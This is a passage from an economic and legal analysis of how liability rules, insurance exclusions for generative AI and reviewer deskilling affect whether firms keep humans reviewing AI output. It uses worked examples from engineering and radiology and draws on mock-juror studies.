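If she instead combines the estimates correctly, she does at least as well as the AI alone at every level of ability, and better as long as she has some evidence that the AI lacks. In the last row, the AI already has all her evidence, so she adds nothing. The case for removing her therefore depends on her continuing to double-count, and Amin and colleagues suggest that training or better software could reduce the habit. They also assume that she knows how accurate each source is and blends the two estimates. A reviewer who can only approve or reject the AI's answer may behave differently.

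The effect also depends on how much of the AI's evidence the engineer already has. If she has less than half, even a weak AI improves her estimate, but if she has more than half, a weak AI makes her less accurate than she would be without it. Above 75% in this example, an engineer using AI is never the most accurate option, and as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the engineer alone to the AI alone.

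A reviewer with separate evidence can be very valuable. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and an AI and a doctor each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. If the AI flags a patient, the chance that she has the disease is only 6.5%. If the doctor also flags her, based on separate evidence, the chance rises to 83%. A doctor who examines the patient may therefore add more than a doctor who looks again at the image the AI used.

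### Reviewers who overrate the AI

Liability gives people less reason to check an AI if they overestimate it. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) models an operator who receives an algorithm's prediction and can investigate further before making a risky decision.

In a simplified version, an AI predicts that a treatment is safe for a patient, but 10% of such predictions are wrong, and the treatment then does $10,000 of harm. The treatment also has a 50% chance of not benefiting the patient. For $100, the doctor can find out whether it would help, and avoid the treatment if it wouldn't. Checking cuts the expected harm from $1,000 to $500, so it is well worth the $100.

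| Doctor's belief about the AI's error rate | Value of checking if she pays for all harm | Share of the harm she must bear before she will check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | $500 | 20% |
| 3% | $150 | 67% |
| 1% | $50 | She never checks |

In the last row, she doesn't check even when she is strictly liable for all the harm. A deployer that trusts its AI too much could likewise drop a review that would have saved it money.

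Overrating the AI also affects the manufacturer. If the operator bears all the liability, the manufacturer can invest less in quality because its customers don't notice the full difference. If the manufacturer bears it all, it invests more, but the operator stops checking. When checking takes little enough effort to be worthwhile, Obidzinski and Oytana suggest giving the operator just enough liability to keep her checking and the manufacturer the rest. A doctor who believes the error rate is 3% would bear two thirds of the liability, and the manufacturer one third.

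They find that negligence can do better. If the manufacturer pays for harm only when its algorithm falls below a set quality, it will generally meet that standard. The operator then pays for the harm and so has a reason to check. Like other negligence standards, this works only if courts can judge what quality to require.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

People who rely on AI may get worse at the work, which could lower their catch rate over time. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in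 the three months afterwards.

It isn't clear that the AI caused the fall. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so different patients or a change over time could also explain it. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, notes that other researchers have disputed that AI was the cause and that a published correction restored a missing variable to the analysis.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

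| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group from the first period to the last, after adjusting for differences between patients. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few procedures in the last period, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

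The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss could be real but temporary. A firm that reviews AI output every day is closer to the Polish situation because its reviewers never stop using AI.

Singh and colleagues describe similar evidence from programming. Programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library gained little speed on average, and became worse at reading and debugging code without help. They would need those skills to review AI-written code.

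If the engineer's catch rate fell by the same proportion as the Polish detection rate, from 50% to about 39%, review would become worth its cost at about $4,600 instead of $3,600. The engineer would take over the whole calculation at about $9,900 instead of $13,333, but that $9,900 threshold would rise if she also made more mistakes when working alone.

### How much practice reviewers need

Bauer calculates how much practice people need to keep their "fallback skill", meaning their ability to rescue a case when the AI fails. He takes the rule for how skill changes from Singh and colleagues. Let h be the share of cases that a person works through instead of just approving the AI's output, π the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed at which unused skill fades. Skill stays constant when learning balances fading:

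φπh = γ(1 − h), so h = γ / (φπ + γ).

A more reliable AI has a lower π, which makes h larger. In the model, people learn only from cases where the AI fails. When failures become rarer, each case they work through teaches them less on average, but their skill fades just as fast when they only approve results, so they have to work through more cases to maintain it.

| Occupation | AI's failure rate | Share of cases people must work through |
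|---|---|---|
| Software development | 30% | 75% |
| Legal research | 25% | 76% |
| Audit | 20% | 75% |
| Radiology | 10% | 92% |

If the failure rate in radiology fell to 1%, the required share would rise to 99%. These shares would remove most of the savings from AI. If the engineer did 75% of the calculations from scratch and reviewed the rest, the average running cost would be $50, compared with $20 for reviewing everything and $60 for using no AI. If the engineer did 92% from scratch, the average would be $56.80.

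Bauer's calibration illustrates how the model behaves and does not estimate causal effects. He took values from published evidence where he could, but the high rate of fading for radiology is based partly on the disputed Polish results. The required share of cases also depends heavily on how much a radiologist learns from checking correct answers. If she learned half as much from this as from dealing with a failure, she would need to work through 67% of cases instead of 92%. A more reliable AI would still require more practice unless she learned equally from both.

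A firm may decide that this much practice isn't worth the cost. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm can choose the most practice when the AI is moderately reliable, because an AI that fails often is hardly worth using and one that never fails needs no human fallback. Strict liability would give the firm more reason to pay for practice, because each failure that nobody fixed would cost it more.

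How a firm divides practice among its workers also depends on whether they can change jobs. If they can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn. If they can, it may give more practice to its most skilled workers to attract them, since they gain the most from a job that maintains their skills.

### Liability caps as a signal of skill

Clients may not be able to tell whether a firm's people have kept their skills, because good AI makes everyone's work look good. Bauer argues that a firm could show its skill by accepting more liability in its contracts. A firm whose people catch more errors expects to pay less, so it can afford a higher cap on its liability for an error.

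Suppose two engineering practices use the same AI, which makes a harmful error in 1% of calculations. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors at one practice and 20% at the other. Each practice considers promising to compensate clients for the errors that remain, up to $10,000 per error. If clients can prove every remaining error, the promise would cost the first practice an average of up to $30 per calculation and the second up to $80. If clients will pay $50 extra per calculation for the promise, only the first practice gains by making it.

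The signal weakens when errors are hard to prove. If clients could prove only half of them, the promise would cost the more skilled practice $15 and the less skilled one $40, and both would gain by making it. The cap would have to exceed $12,500 to deter the less skilled practice. But a practice can't credibly promise more than it could pay, and some legal systems limit the damages that a contract can set. If the cap is very low, clients may not find it worth suing.

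The signal also fails when someone else pays the claims. Bauer gives the example of the NHS, where a common fund covers negligence claims and doesn't charge hospitals according to their own records. A skilled hospital then saves little by having fewer claims, so its acceptance of liability is weak evidence of its skill.

If the law made both practices strictly liable without a cap, neither could stand out by promising to pay more. But the skilled practice could still charge less, because it would expect to pay less in damages. Contractual caps matter mainly to clients, since a passer-by under a balcony has no contract with the engineer.

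### What a lower catch rate does to the thresholds

A lower catch rate always makes reviewed AI less attractive, but whether the firm replaces it with unreviewed AI or with the engineer working alone depends on which makes fewer errors. In the next table, the engineer makes a harmful error in 0.2% of the calculations she does alone.

| Catch rate | AI errs in 1% of cases | AI errs in 0.1% of cases |
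|---|---|---|
| 70% | AI alone up to $2,571, reviewed AI up to $40,000, then the engineer | AI alone up to $25,714, then reviewed AI |
| 50% | AI alone up to $3,600, reviewed AI up to $13,333, then the engineer | AI alone up to $36,000, then reviewed AI |
| 20% | AI alone up to $7,250, then the engineer | AI alone up to $90,000, then reviewed AI |
| 0% | AI alone up to $7,250, then the engineer | AI alone for every job |

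When review is poor, a practice with the less accurate AI uses AI alone on more of the less harmful jobs and gives more of the most harmful ones back to the engineer. A practice with the more accurate AI also uses AI alone on more jobs, but doesn't give more back to the engineer.

If reviewers catch no errors, review adds $18 to the cost of each calculation without making it safer, so a strictly liable practice that knew this would drop review. Under a negligence rule, the practice might keep review as evidence that it took care.

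A reviewer can even introduce more harmful errors than she catches. Suppose the engineer again turns one correct calculation in 1,000 into a harmful one, but the AI errs in only 0.1% of cases and she catches 20% of those errors. Review then raises the rate of harmful errors from 0.1% to about 0.18%. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to catch, but she may spoil correct work as often as before.

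## Insurance, limited assets and the cost that reaches the firm

The thresholds for review and for using an engineer alone assume that the practice pays for all the harm its errors cause. Real firms often pay less, because some victims never sue, some lose in court, and a firm can't pay more than it owns. Insurance can bring a firm's cost closer to the expected harm. But if insurers refuse to cover AI, some firms may be unable to use it.

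### From harm to payment

Let q be the chance that a harmful error leads to a payment. If the payment covers the full harm H, the expected liability on an unreviewed calculation falls from p_A·H to p_A·q·H. When only one victim in three recovers damages, the level of harm at which review becomes worthwhile for the firm rises from $3,600 to $10,800, and the level at which the firm uses the engineer instead of the AI rises from $13,333 to $40,000.

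Strict liability raises q because victims no longer have to prove carelessness. But they must still discover the error, trace it to the firm and find a lawyer who will take the case. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined 1984 hospital records from New York, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. When AI reads scans, a patient may not know that no radiologist looked at hers.

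Damages can also be smaller or larger than the harm. Many American states cap compensation for pain and suffering in malpractice cases, while courts can add punitive damages to compensation. If one victim in three recovers damages, tripling the award would bring the review threshold back to $3,600. But courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful firm would seldom pay them.

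Contracts determine how much of the damages a deployer can pass to the developer. An insurance newsletter quoted in the online discussion *AI Insurance Problem* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft cap their liability at twelve months of fees. A practice that buys 5,000 calculations a year at $2 each could recover at most $10,000, no matter how many beams failed. The cap binds only the customer who agreed to it, so an injured passer-by could still sue the developer.

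If the developer instead promises to cover the practice's losses (an indemnity), the practice has little reason to review, just as when the law makes the developer pay.

### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it would owe. Let A be the assets it could lose over one error. When H is larger than A, the firm's expected liability is p·A, not p·H, and harm beyond A costs it nothing.

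Suppose the practice has $3,000 in assets per error. On every job where an error would do at least $3,000 of harm, its costs are:

- AI alone: $2 + 0.01 × $3,000 = **$32**
- Reviewed AI: $20 + 0.005 × $3,000 = $35
- Engineer alone: $60 + 0.002 × $3,000 = $66

AI alone is also cheapest when the harm is below $3,000, so this practice never reviews the AI's work, whatever the size of the harm. Review is worth its cost only if a firm's assets exceed r / (p_A·d) = $3,600, and the engineer is worth the cost only if they exceed $13,333.

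| Assets per error | Harm of $2,000 | Harm of $10,000 | Harm of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | AI alone | AI alone | AI alone |
| $10,000 | AI alone | Reviewed AI | Reviewed AI |
| $50,000 | AI alone | Reviewed AI | Engineer alone |

Strict liability therefore fails to deter the firm when the harm is largest. Once the harm is included, a calculation on the million-dollar job costs $10,002 with unreviewed AI and $2,060 with the engineer, but the practice with the fewest assets still uses the AI.

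Few engineering practices have so few assets, but more reliable AI would put richer ones in the same position. If the AI made a harmful error once in 100,000 calculations, review would be worth its cost only when at least $3.6 million was at stake. For a beam above a school, where a collapse would do $50 million of harm, an $18 review would prevent $250 of expected harm. But it would reduce the expected loss of a practice with $3 million in assets by only $15, so the practice would skip it. As errors become rarer, review is worthwhile only for larger harms, which fewer firms could pay for.

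Negligence can work better than strict liability for firms with few assets. If courts treat unreviewed AI as careless and reviewed AI as careful, the practice with $3,000 in assets pays $32 for AI alone and $20 for reviewed AI, so it keeps the reviewer. Review removes all of the practice's liability under negligence but only half under strict liability. Switching from negligence to strict liability could therefore lead poorly funded firms to remove people from the most dangerous work.

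### The priced liability wedge

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe a similar gap across the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth of ability). In their model, the cost of automating work falls quickly as computing improves, while the cost of verifying it depends on scarce human time. Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify falls into a "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms gain from leaving it unverified and other people bear much of the risk.

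A priced liability wedge is the amount liability adds to a firm's cost of using AI output that may be wrong. On a beam with $20,000 of potential harm, the wedge is $200 for AI alone and $100 for reviewed AI. For the practice with $3,000 in assets, it falls to $30 and $15. The practice then doesn't bear most of the expected harm, and review would cost it $18 but save only $15 in liability.

Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms bear rare but very large losses, and they expect businesses to earn money by guaranteeing AI's results. Both require someone to price the risk, and many insurers are reluctant to do so.

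### When premiums follow the risk

An insured firm pays a regular premium instead of occasional damages. If the insurer charges exactly the expected claims for each job and way of doing it, the practice pays $0.01H for unreviewed AI, $0.005H for reviewed AI and $0.002H for the engineer. The thresholds stay at $3,600 and $13,333. A large claim can no longer ruin the practice, so it has less reason to avoid AI out of fear of one.

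This works only if the insurer can tell which mode the practice uses. With a flat premium, the practice gains from review only by avoiding its deductible, the part of each claim it pays itself. A $2,500 deductible gives it the same incentives as having $2,500 in assets, so it uses AI alone for every job.

Insurers may also charge extra for risks they don't understand. If they doubled the premium for the AI's errors but not the engineer's, review would become worthwhile at $1,800, and the engineer would take over at $5,000. People would do more of the work because of uncertainty about the AI, even if its true error rate was no higher.

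A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance. Full cover for unreviewed AI on a $20,000 job would cost the poorest practice $200, but without cover it expects to lose only $30. If its clients or the law required full cover, unreviewed AI would cost it $202 in total, compared with $120 and $100 for the other two options, and it would choose the engineer, the cheapest of the three.

### How an exclusion makes adoption jump

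An exclusion is a clause that removes a type of claim from a policy. Suppose the practice needs insurance to win clients, the AI errs in 1% of cases, and the potential harm is spread evenly across its jobs from zero to $20,000.

| Insurance terms | AI alone | Reviewed AI | Engineer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium follows the risk | 18% | 49% | 33% |
| AI covered only if an engineer reviews it | 0% | 67% | 33% |
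| No cover for AI errors | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The practice could move from the first row to the last on the day its policy renews, even though neither the AI nor the harm has changed. This is a true jump in adoption, and it would reverse if the insurer restored the cover. The jump comes from the terms of the policy, so it could happen under negligence as well as strict liability.

A large practice could instead pay its own claims and keep its old thresholds. If its clients didn't ask about insurance, the practice with $3,000 in assets would use AI alone for everything. An exclusion could therefore stop firms that need insurance from using AI, while firms with little to lose use it without review.

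### The insurance market in 2026

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it with hacking losses, which standard policies covered by accident until insurers excluded them and sold separate cyber policies.

The main AI exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for American insurers. Its optional clauses for general liability policies took effect in January 2026:

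| Form | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and "advertising injury" such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and property damage from products or completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a trained system with the "ability to create content or responses". That clearly covers a chatbot, but a court might have to decide whether it also covers software that reports a scan as normal.

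The words "arising out of" make the exclusion broad. Rosanes (2026) writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a contractor who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on an otherwise conventional project. The insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the clause might apply even if it was a consultant who used the AI. Human review doesn't restore cover, so the clause gives a firm no reason to prefer reviewed AI to AI alone. A firm that has already used AI on a project loses little further cover by using more of it.

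The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force, according to Rosanes. There had been none in mid-2025. Insurers including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to allow exclusions, and regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, published by Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents, gives a lower approval rate of just over 41%. Regulators had rejected less than 1%, so many requests were probably still pending.

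Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. Insurers may apply one only to their riskiest customers. In an article that Carrier Management (2026) republished in July, the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin said that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use the exclusions, and that broad ones could drive customers away.

General liability policies also usually leave out professional mistakes, which doctors and engineers insure separately. The ISO forms therefore matter more to the builder than to the clinic or the engineering practice. An "absolute" AI exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley threatens professionals more directly because it applies to errors and omissions policies, the usual insurance for professional mistakes. According to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the clause applies to any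 actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity".

Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now state explicitly that their policies cover AI. Most cyber insurers are also clarifying their policies rather than excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). They still have to decide how to handle difficult cases, such as an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision.

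Munich Re and several start-ups, including Armilla, sell separate AI policies with limits between $2 million and $50 million. PYMNTS reports annual premiums for these policies from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Testudo, another start-up, designed a policy that covers injuries and property damage for firms that use other companies' generative AI. The company does not insure the AI's developers. Trades Coverage found no replacement policy for contractors among those sold under ordinary state approval, so a small builder may struggle to buy back the coverage that an exclusion removes.

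The conditions on these policies will determine whether firms keep people in the work. Big "I" reports a prediction that some insurers will restore cover for AI use that a firm discloses and can document. Snape (2026), in *California's new AI restrictions raise fresh questions for EPLI*, reports that human oversight is also becoming more important to insurers of employment claims. But a record of human approval is weak evidence of good review, for insurers as well as courts. Testudo promises to avoid time-consuming audits, which makes its policy easier to buy but makes it harder to offer lower premiums to firms that review well.

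Experts disagree about whether insurers will reduce the risk. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage safety. A post from the Institute for Law & AI replies that insurers have considerable room to do so, but it also argues for intervention.

In September 2026, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington argued that insurers' retreat from AI could slow its adoption. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to build a strong American market for AI insurance, so that insurance speeds up adoption instead.

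His argument is plausible for firms that can't work without insurance, but contractors' use of AI shows little sign of slowing so far. Rosanes cites a survey in which 38% of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17% in 2025, while the exclusions were spreading. Many contractors may not have noticed the exclusions, so AI use could still slow once insurers start refusing claims.

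### One fault, many claims

Insurers have good reason to treat AI errors differently from human ones, because one faulty model can fail for all its users at once, whereas two engineers rarely make the same mistake on the same day. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which could pass thousands of defective units before anyone noticed.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance per year of a €400,000 claim. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer expects ten a year and will rarely see more than 20, so €8 million is usually enough to pay them. Now suppose all the clinics use the same AI, which has a 1% chance per year of failing and causing a claim at every clinic. The average cost is still €4 million a year, but the insurer needs €400 million to cover a year in which the AI fails. If it costs 5% a year to hold that money in reserve,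 the reserve adds €20,000 to each clinic's annual premium, compared with €400 when the claims are unrelated.

A clinic could therefore pay several times as much to insure an AI as to insure radiologists with the same average error rate. The extra charge reflects a real cost of relying on one model, and it gives people an advantage that error rates don't show. According to Claims Journal, some insurers are discussing a simpler response, which is to exclude events in which a single model causes losses at many organisations.

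Shared faults also make more firms judgment-proof. Suppose a practice does 5,000 calculations a year and has $500,000 in assets. One year in ten, a bad software update causes 500 beam errors, each doing $10,000 of harm. The average error rate is still 1% and the expected harm still $100 a calculation. But the practice can pay only a tenth of the $5 million, so its expected liability is $10 a calculation. An $18 review wouldn't be worthwhile for the practice even if it prevented every error. Review would be especially valuable to everyone else, because an engineer who noticed the fault on the first few beams could stop the rest.

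A second AI could do the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that two AIs may share the same blind spots. A $1 check that caught only 10% of errors would still pay for itself once the harm at stake reached $1,000. The danger is that the engineering practice will assume the AI's check is as good as the engineer's and stop paying for hers.

The Insurance Business article *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a study of these risks by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The company estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, it thinks the wider loss could reach trillions if insurers withdrew cover and businesses lost interest in AI. The company certifies and insures AI agents, and such a forecast would encourage firms to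 buy the kind of insurance it sells.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s, when a rare accident could have cost more than any company or insurer could pay. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed this. Reactor operators must carry private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all of them contribute to a shared fund. The law caps their total liability. After a serious accident, operators give up most of their usual legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

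In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for developers of the most advanced AI. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes, and would have to carry insurance.

A liability cap combined with compulsory insurance can strengthen a company's incentive to be careful, because bankruptcy already limits what an uninsured company pays. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets could cause $500 billion of harm. Without insurance, it would consider only the first $50 billion. With a $200 billion cap and compulsory insurance up to that amount, its premium could reflect four times as much harm. Trout thinks a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to reduce their activity rather than take more care.

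Compulsory insurance also addresses overconfidence. The developers that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium replaces their estimate with the insurer's. Trout expects insurers to study how a major accident could happen, because there are too few past cases to calculate the risk from. They would probably pool their money to cover such large losses, as nuclear insurers do, and would then share an interest in inspections and safety research.

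Claims under the American nuclear scheme have never come near its cap. Its largest test, the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, led to payments of about $70 million. Nuclear insurers also have only a few dozen sites to send specialist engineers to, while an AI model may have thousands of deployers.

Nuclear law makes a plant's operator liable even when the reactor's supplier was at fault, and the operator also decides how many people work in the control room. Trout would make the AI's developer liable, but the developer usually doesn't decide whether a hospital has a doctor approve each dose an AI agent orders. Under that rule, if a faulty model sent wrong doses to patients in hundreds of hospitals and the event counted as a catastrophe, the hospitals would owe the victims nothing. Liability for such an event would then give hospitals no reason to keep the doctors who approve doses, unless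 the developer or its insurer charged more for use without that review.

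## Evidence that liability changes the use of new technology

The thresholds in the beam example assume that a firm knows its expected liability and acts on it. Economists have tested similar assumptions mainly in American medicine, where accident law changed at different times for different hospitals and device makers. Hospitals and device makers responded to these changes, sometimes strongly, but higher liability discouraged some technologies and encouraged others.

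### Medical devices

In 1990, numerous lawsuits drove Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, into bankruptcy. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw material and had far more money. DuPont won every case, but Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, report that this took ten years and cost over $40 million. DuPont's revenue from these implants had been a few thousand dollars. Many suppliers of polymers and silicone stopped selling to makers of permanent implants of any kind.

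Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw implants and silicone breast implants, which had caused similar lawsuits. The two groups had followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American firms cut back more than foreign firms, which could buy polymers elsewhere. Lost supplies therefore probably explain the fall better than patients' loss of confidence. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

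A similar withdrawal could happen with AI. A developer that sells one general model to thousands of industries might earn little from hospitals but face most of its lawsuits there, so it could forbid clinical use. Hospitals would then lose the option of using AI all at once, whatever their own thresholds for replacing people with it.

Liability encouraged innovation when it fell on the doctors who use medical devices. Between 1985 and 2005, many US states capped damages for pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found about 14% fewer patents for medical instruments in states with caps. The fall was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and close to zero in dentistry and optics. Patents for measuring instruments outside medicine didn't fall. Galasso and Luo's explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices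 that make mistakes less likely, which they call "defensive adoption", and that caps weaken this demand.

Their model in *Punishing Robots* shows how both results can be true. Let b be the profit from a technology, r the chance that it injures someone, and H the firm's expected cost from a lawsuit after an injury. The firm's research effort on a new technology (N) to replace an old one (O) is

x = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)H.

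Higher liability increases the effort if the new technology is safer than the old one and reduces it if the new one is riskier. Suppose the new technology would add 0.2 to profit and H is 5. If it lowers the chance of injury by two percentage points, the effort is 0.3. If it raises the chance by two points, the effort is 0.1. Doubling H to 10 raises the effort to 0.4 in the first case and reduces it to zero in the second.

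An AI that points out tumours to a radiologist is a safer technology in this sense, so higher liability should increase its sales. An AI that replaces the radiologist is safer only if it misses fewer tumours than she does.

Lawsuits already under way have a narrower effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 large device makers from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced a total of 37 mass litigations. During the litigation, which typically lasted seven years, the firms that patients sued introduced about 40% fewer new products in the affected category. Product introductions recovered soon afterwards, and the firms' patenting and new products in other categories did not decline. Devices introduced after the litigation had fewer and less severe reported accidents than those introduced before.

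Outside medicine, the evidence is older and weaker. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. At average liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, but at very high costs it reduced research. They compared firms in a single period instead of following a change in the law, so the link may exist partly because firms with complicated products both do more research and face more claims.

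Bad publicity alone can also lead to safer products. In late 2009, newspapers reported that CT scanners had given patients too much radiation. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, also by Galasso and Luo, finds that makers responded with more devices that limit the dose, although liability law had not changed.

### What hospitals and doctors adopt

Patents are only indirect evidence of whether hospitals use a technology. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology*, studied hospitals' adoption decisions directly, using American data from 1994 to 2007. During this period, some states made it easier for patients' lawyers to obtain electronic records. Hospitals became one third less likely to adopt electronic medical records after such a rule took effect.

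The new rules changed the chance that a mistake would lead to a payment and the cost of defending a claim, but left the standard of care and the damages the same. Miller and Tucker describe a case in which a patient left quadriplegic by surgery first blamed the surgeon. A time stamp in the electronic record then cast doubt on whether the anaesthetist had been in the room throughout. The rules deterred hospitals more in states with many of the kinds of claims that such records could support, and they deterred small hospitals most. AI systems keep even more detailed records, including how long a doctor looked at a warning before dismissing it.

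Malpractice law can also affect when doctors adopt an innovation. Courts in some American states judge doctors against national practice, and courts in others against local practice. Healthcare Economist's *How does the legal system impact physician adoption of new medical innovations?* (2026) summarises research by Mushinski and Zahran, who used birth records from 1990 to 2002 to study vaginal births after an earlier caesarean. Doctors judged against national practice were slower to adopt an innovation before it became part of that practice, and quicker afterwards. This fits the prediction that a change in the negligence standard can move a whole profession at once, though the innovation was a way of delivering babies and not a machine.

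Changing a liability rule may have less effect than expected. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina made it much harder to win a malpractice claim against emergency doctors by requiring proof of gross negligence. A study found that the change had little effect on how often these doctors ordered advanced scans, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Even malpractice reform docs are still defensive*. The doctors may have been ordering scans out of habit or for their patients' sake. They may also have feared the lawsuit itself, with its years of stress, more than the damages, which an insurer usually pays.

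### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules an AI

Few lawsuits over medical AI have reached a verdict. Sánchez notes that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor by September 2026. Researchers have therefore used invented cases and mock jurors.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI.

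| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. Agreeing with the AI helped her defense only slightly unless jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong, but disagreeing with it when it was right hurt her defense badly. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to order further tests whenever the AI raises an alarm, even if she thinks the alarm is false.

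The same team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered, using a version in which the AI always found the bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of 282 participants thought she had breached her duty if she read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The share fell to 53% if she had also read the scan before seeing that result.

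This gives a rough idea of what an extra reading is worth to a clinic under negligence. Suppose a radiologist wrongly overrules a correct alarm once in 10,000 scans, and €400,000 is at stake each time. If the first reading lowers the chance of losing by 22 percentage points, it saves the clinic

1/10,000 × 0.22 × €400,000 = €8.80 per scan.

In the experiment, though, the first reading made the radiologist look more careful but didn't prevent the error. A strictly liable clinic would gain nothing from looking careful, so it would pay for the extra reading only if that caught more tumours or bleeds. It may well do so, since readers tend to find more of what the AI misses when they read scans on their own.

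The pattern is less one-sided when the AI recommends a treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. Her doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, which was for either the standard dose or an unusual one. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

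| | Accepts standard advice | Rejects standard advice | Accepts unusual advice | Rejects unusual advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| German adults | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| German physicians | 6.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |

All three groups thought worst of the doctor who rejected standard advice. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, they rated following it and refusing it about equally. This counts against the common fear that doctors will be punished for trusting an AI over established practice. The German physicians' ratings are the most relevant to German law, because courts there rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. But the participants gave their ratings after reading a short description, while a real jury would hear experts argue for days and might change its mind.

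Together with the radiology results, these findings suggest that fear of liability could keep human reviewers in their jobs while weakening their review. In the beam example, the engineer is useful only when she disagrees with the AI. If she expects trouble for disagreeing, she will do it less often and catch a smaller share of its errors.

Jurors may also blame the AI itself, which can't pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 Americans cases involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and accidental data loss. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers told these participants that the law doesn't allow this and asked them to reassign that share to the deployer, the user or the victim. Depending on the measure, some of the blame went to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had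 blamed the AI.

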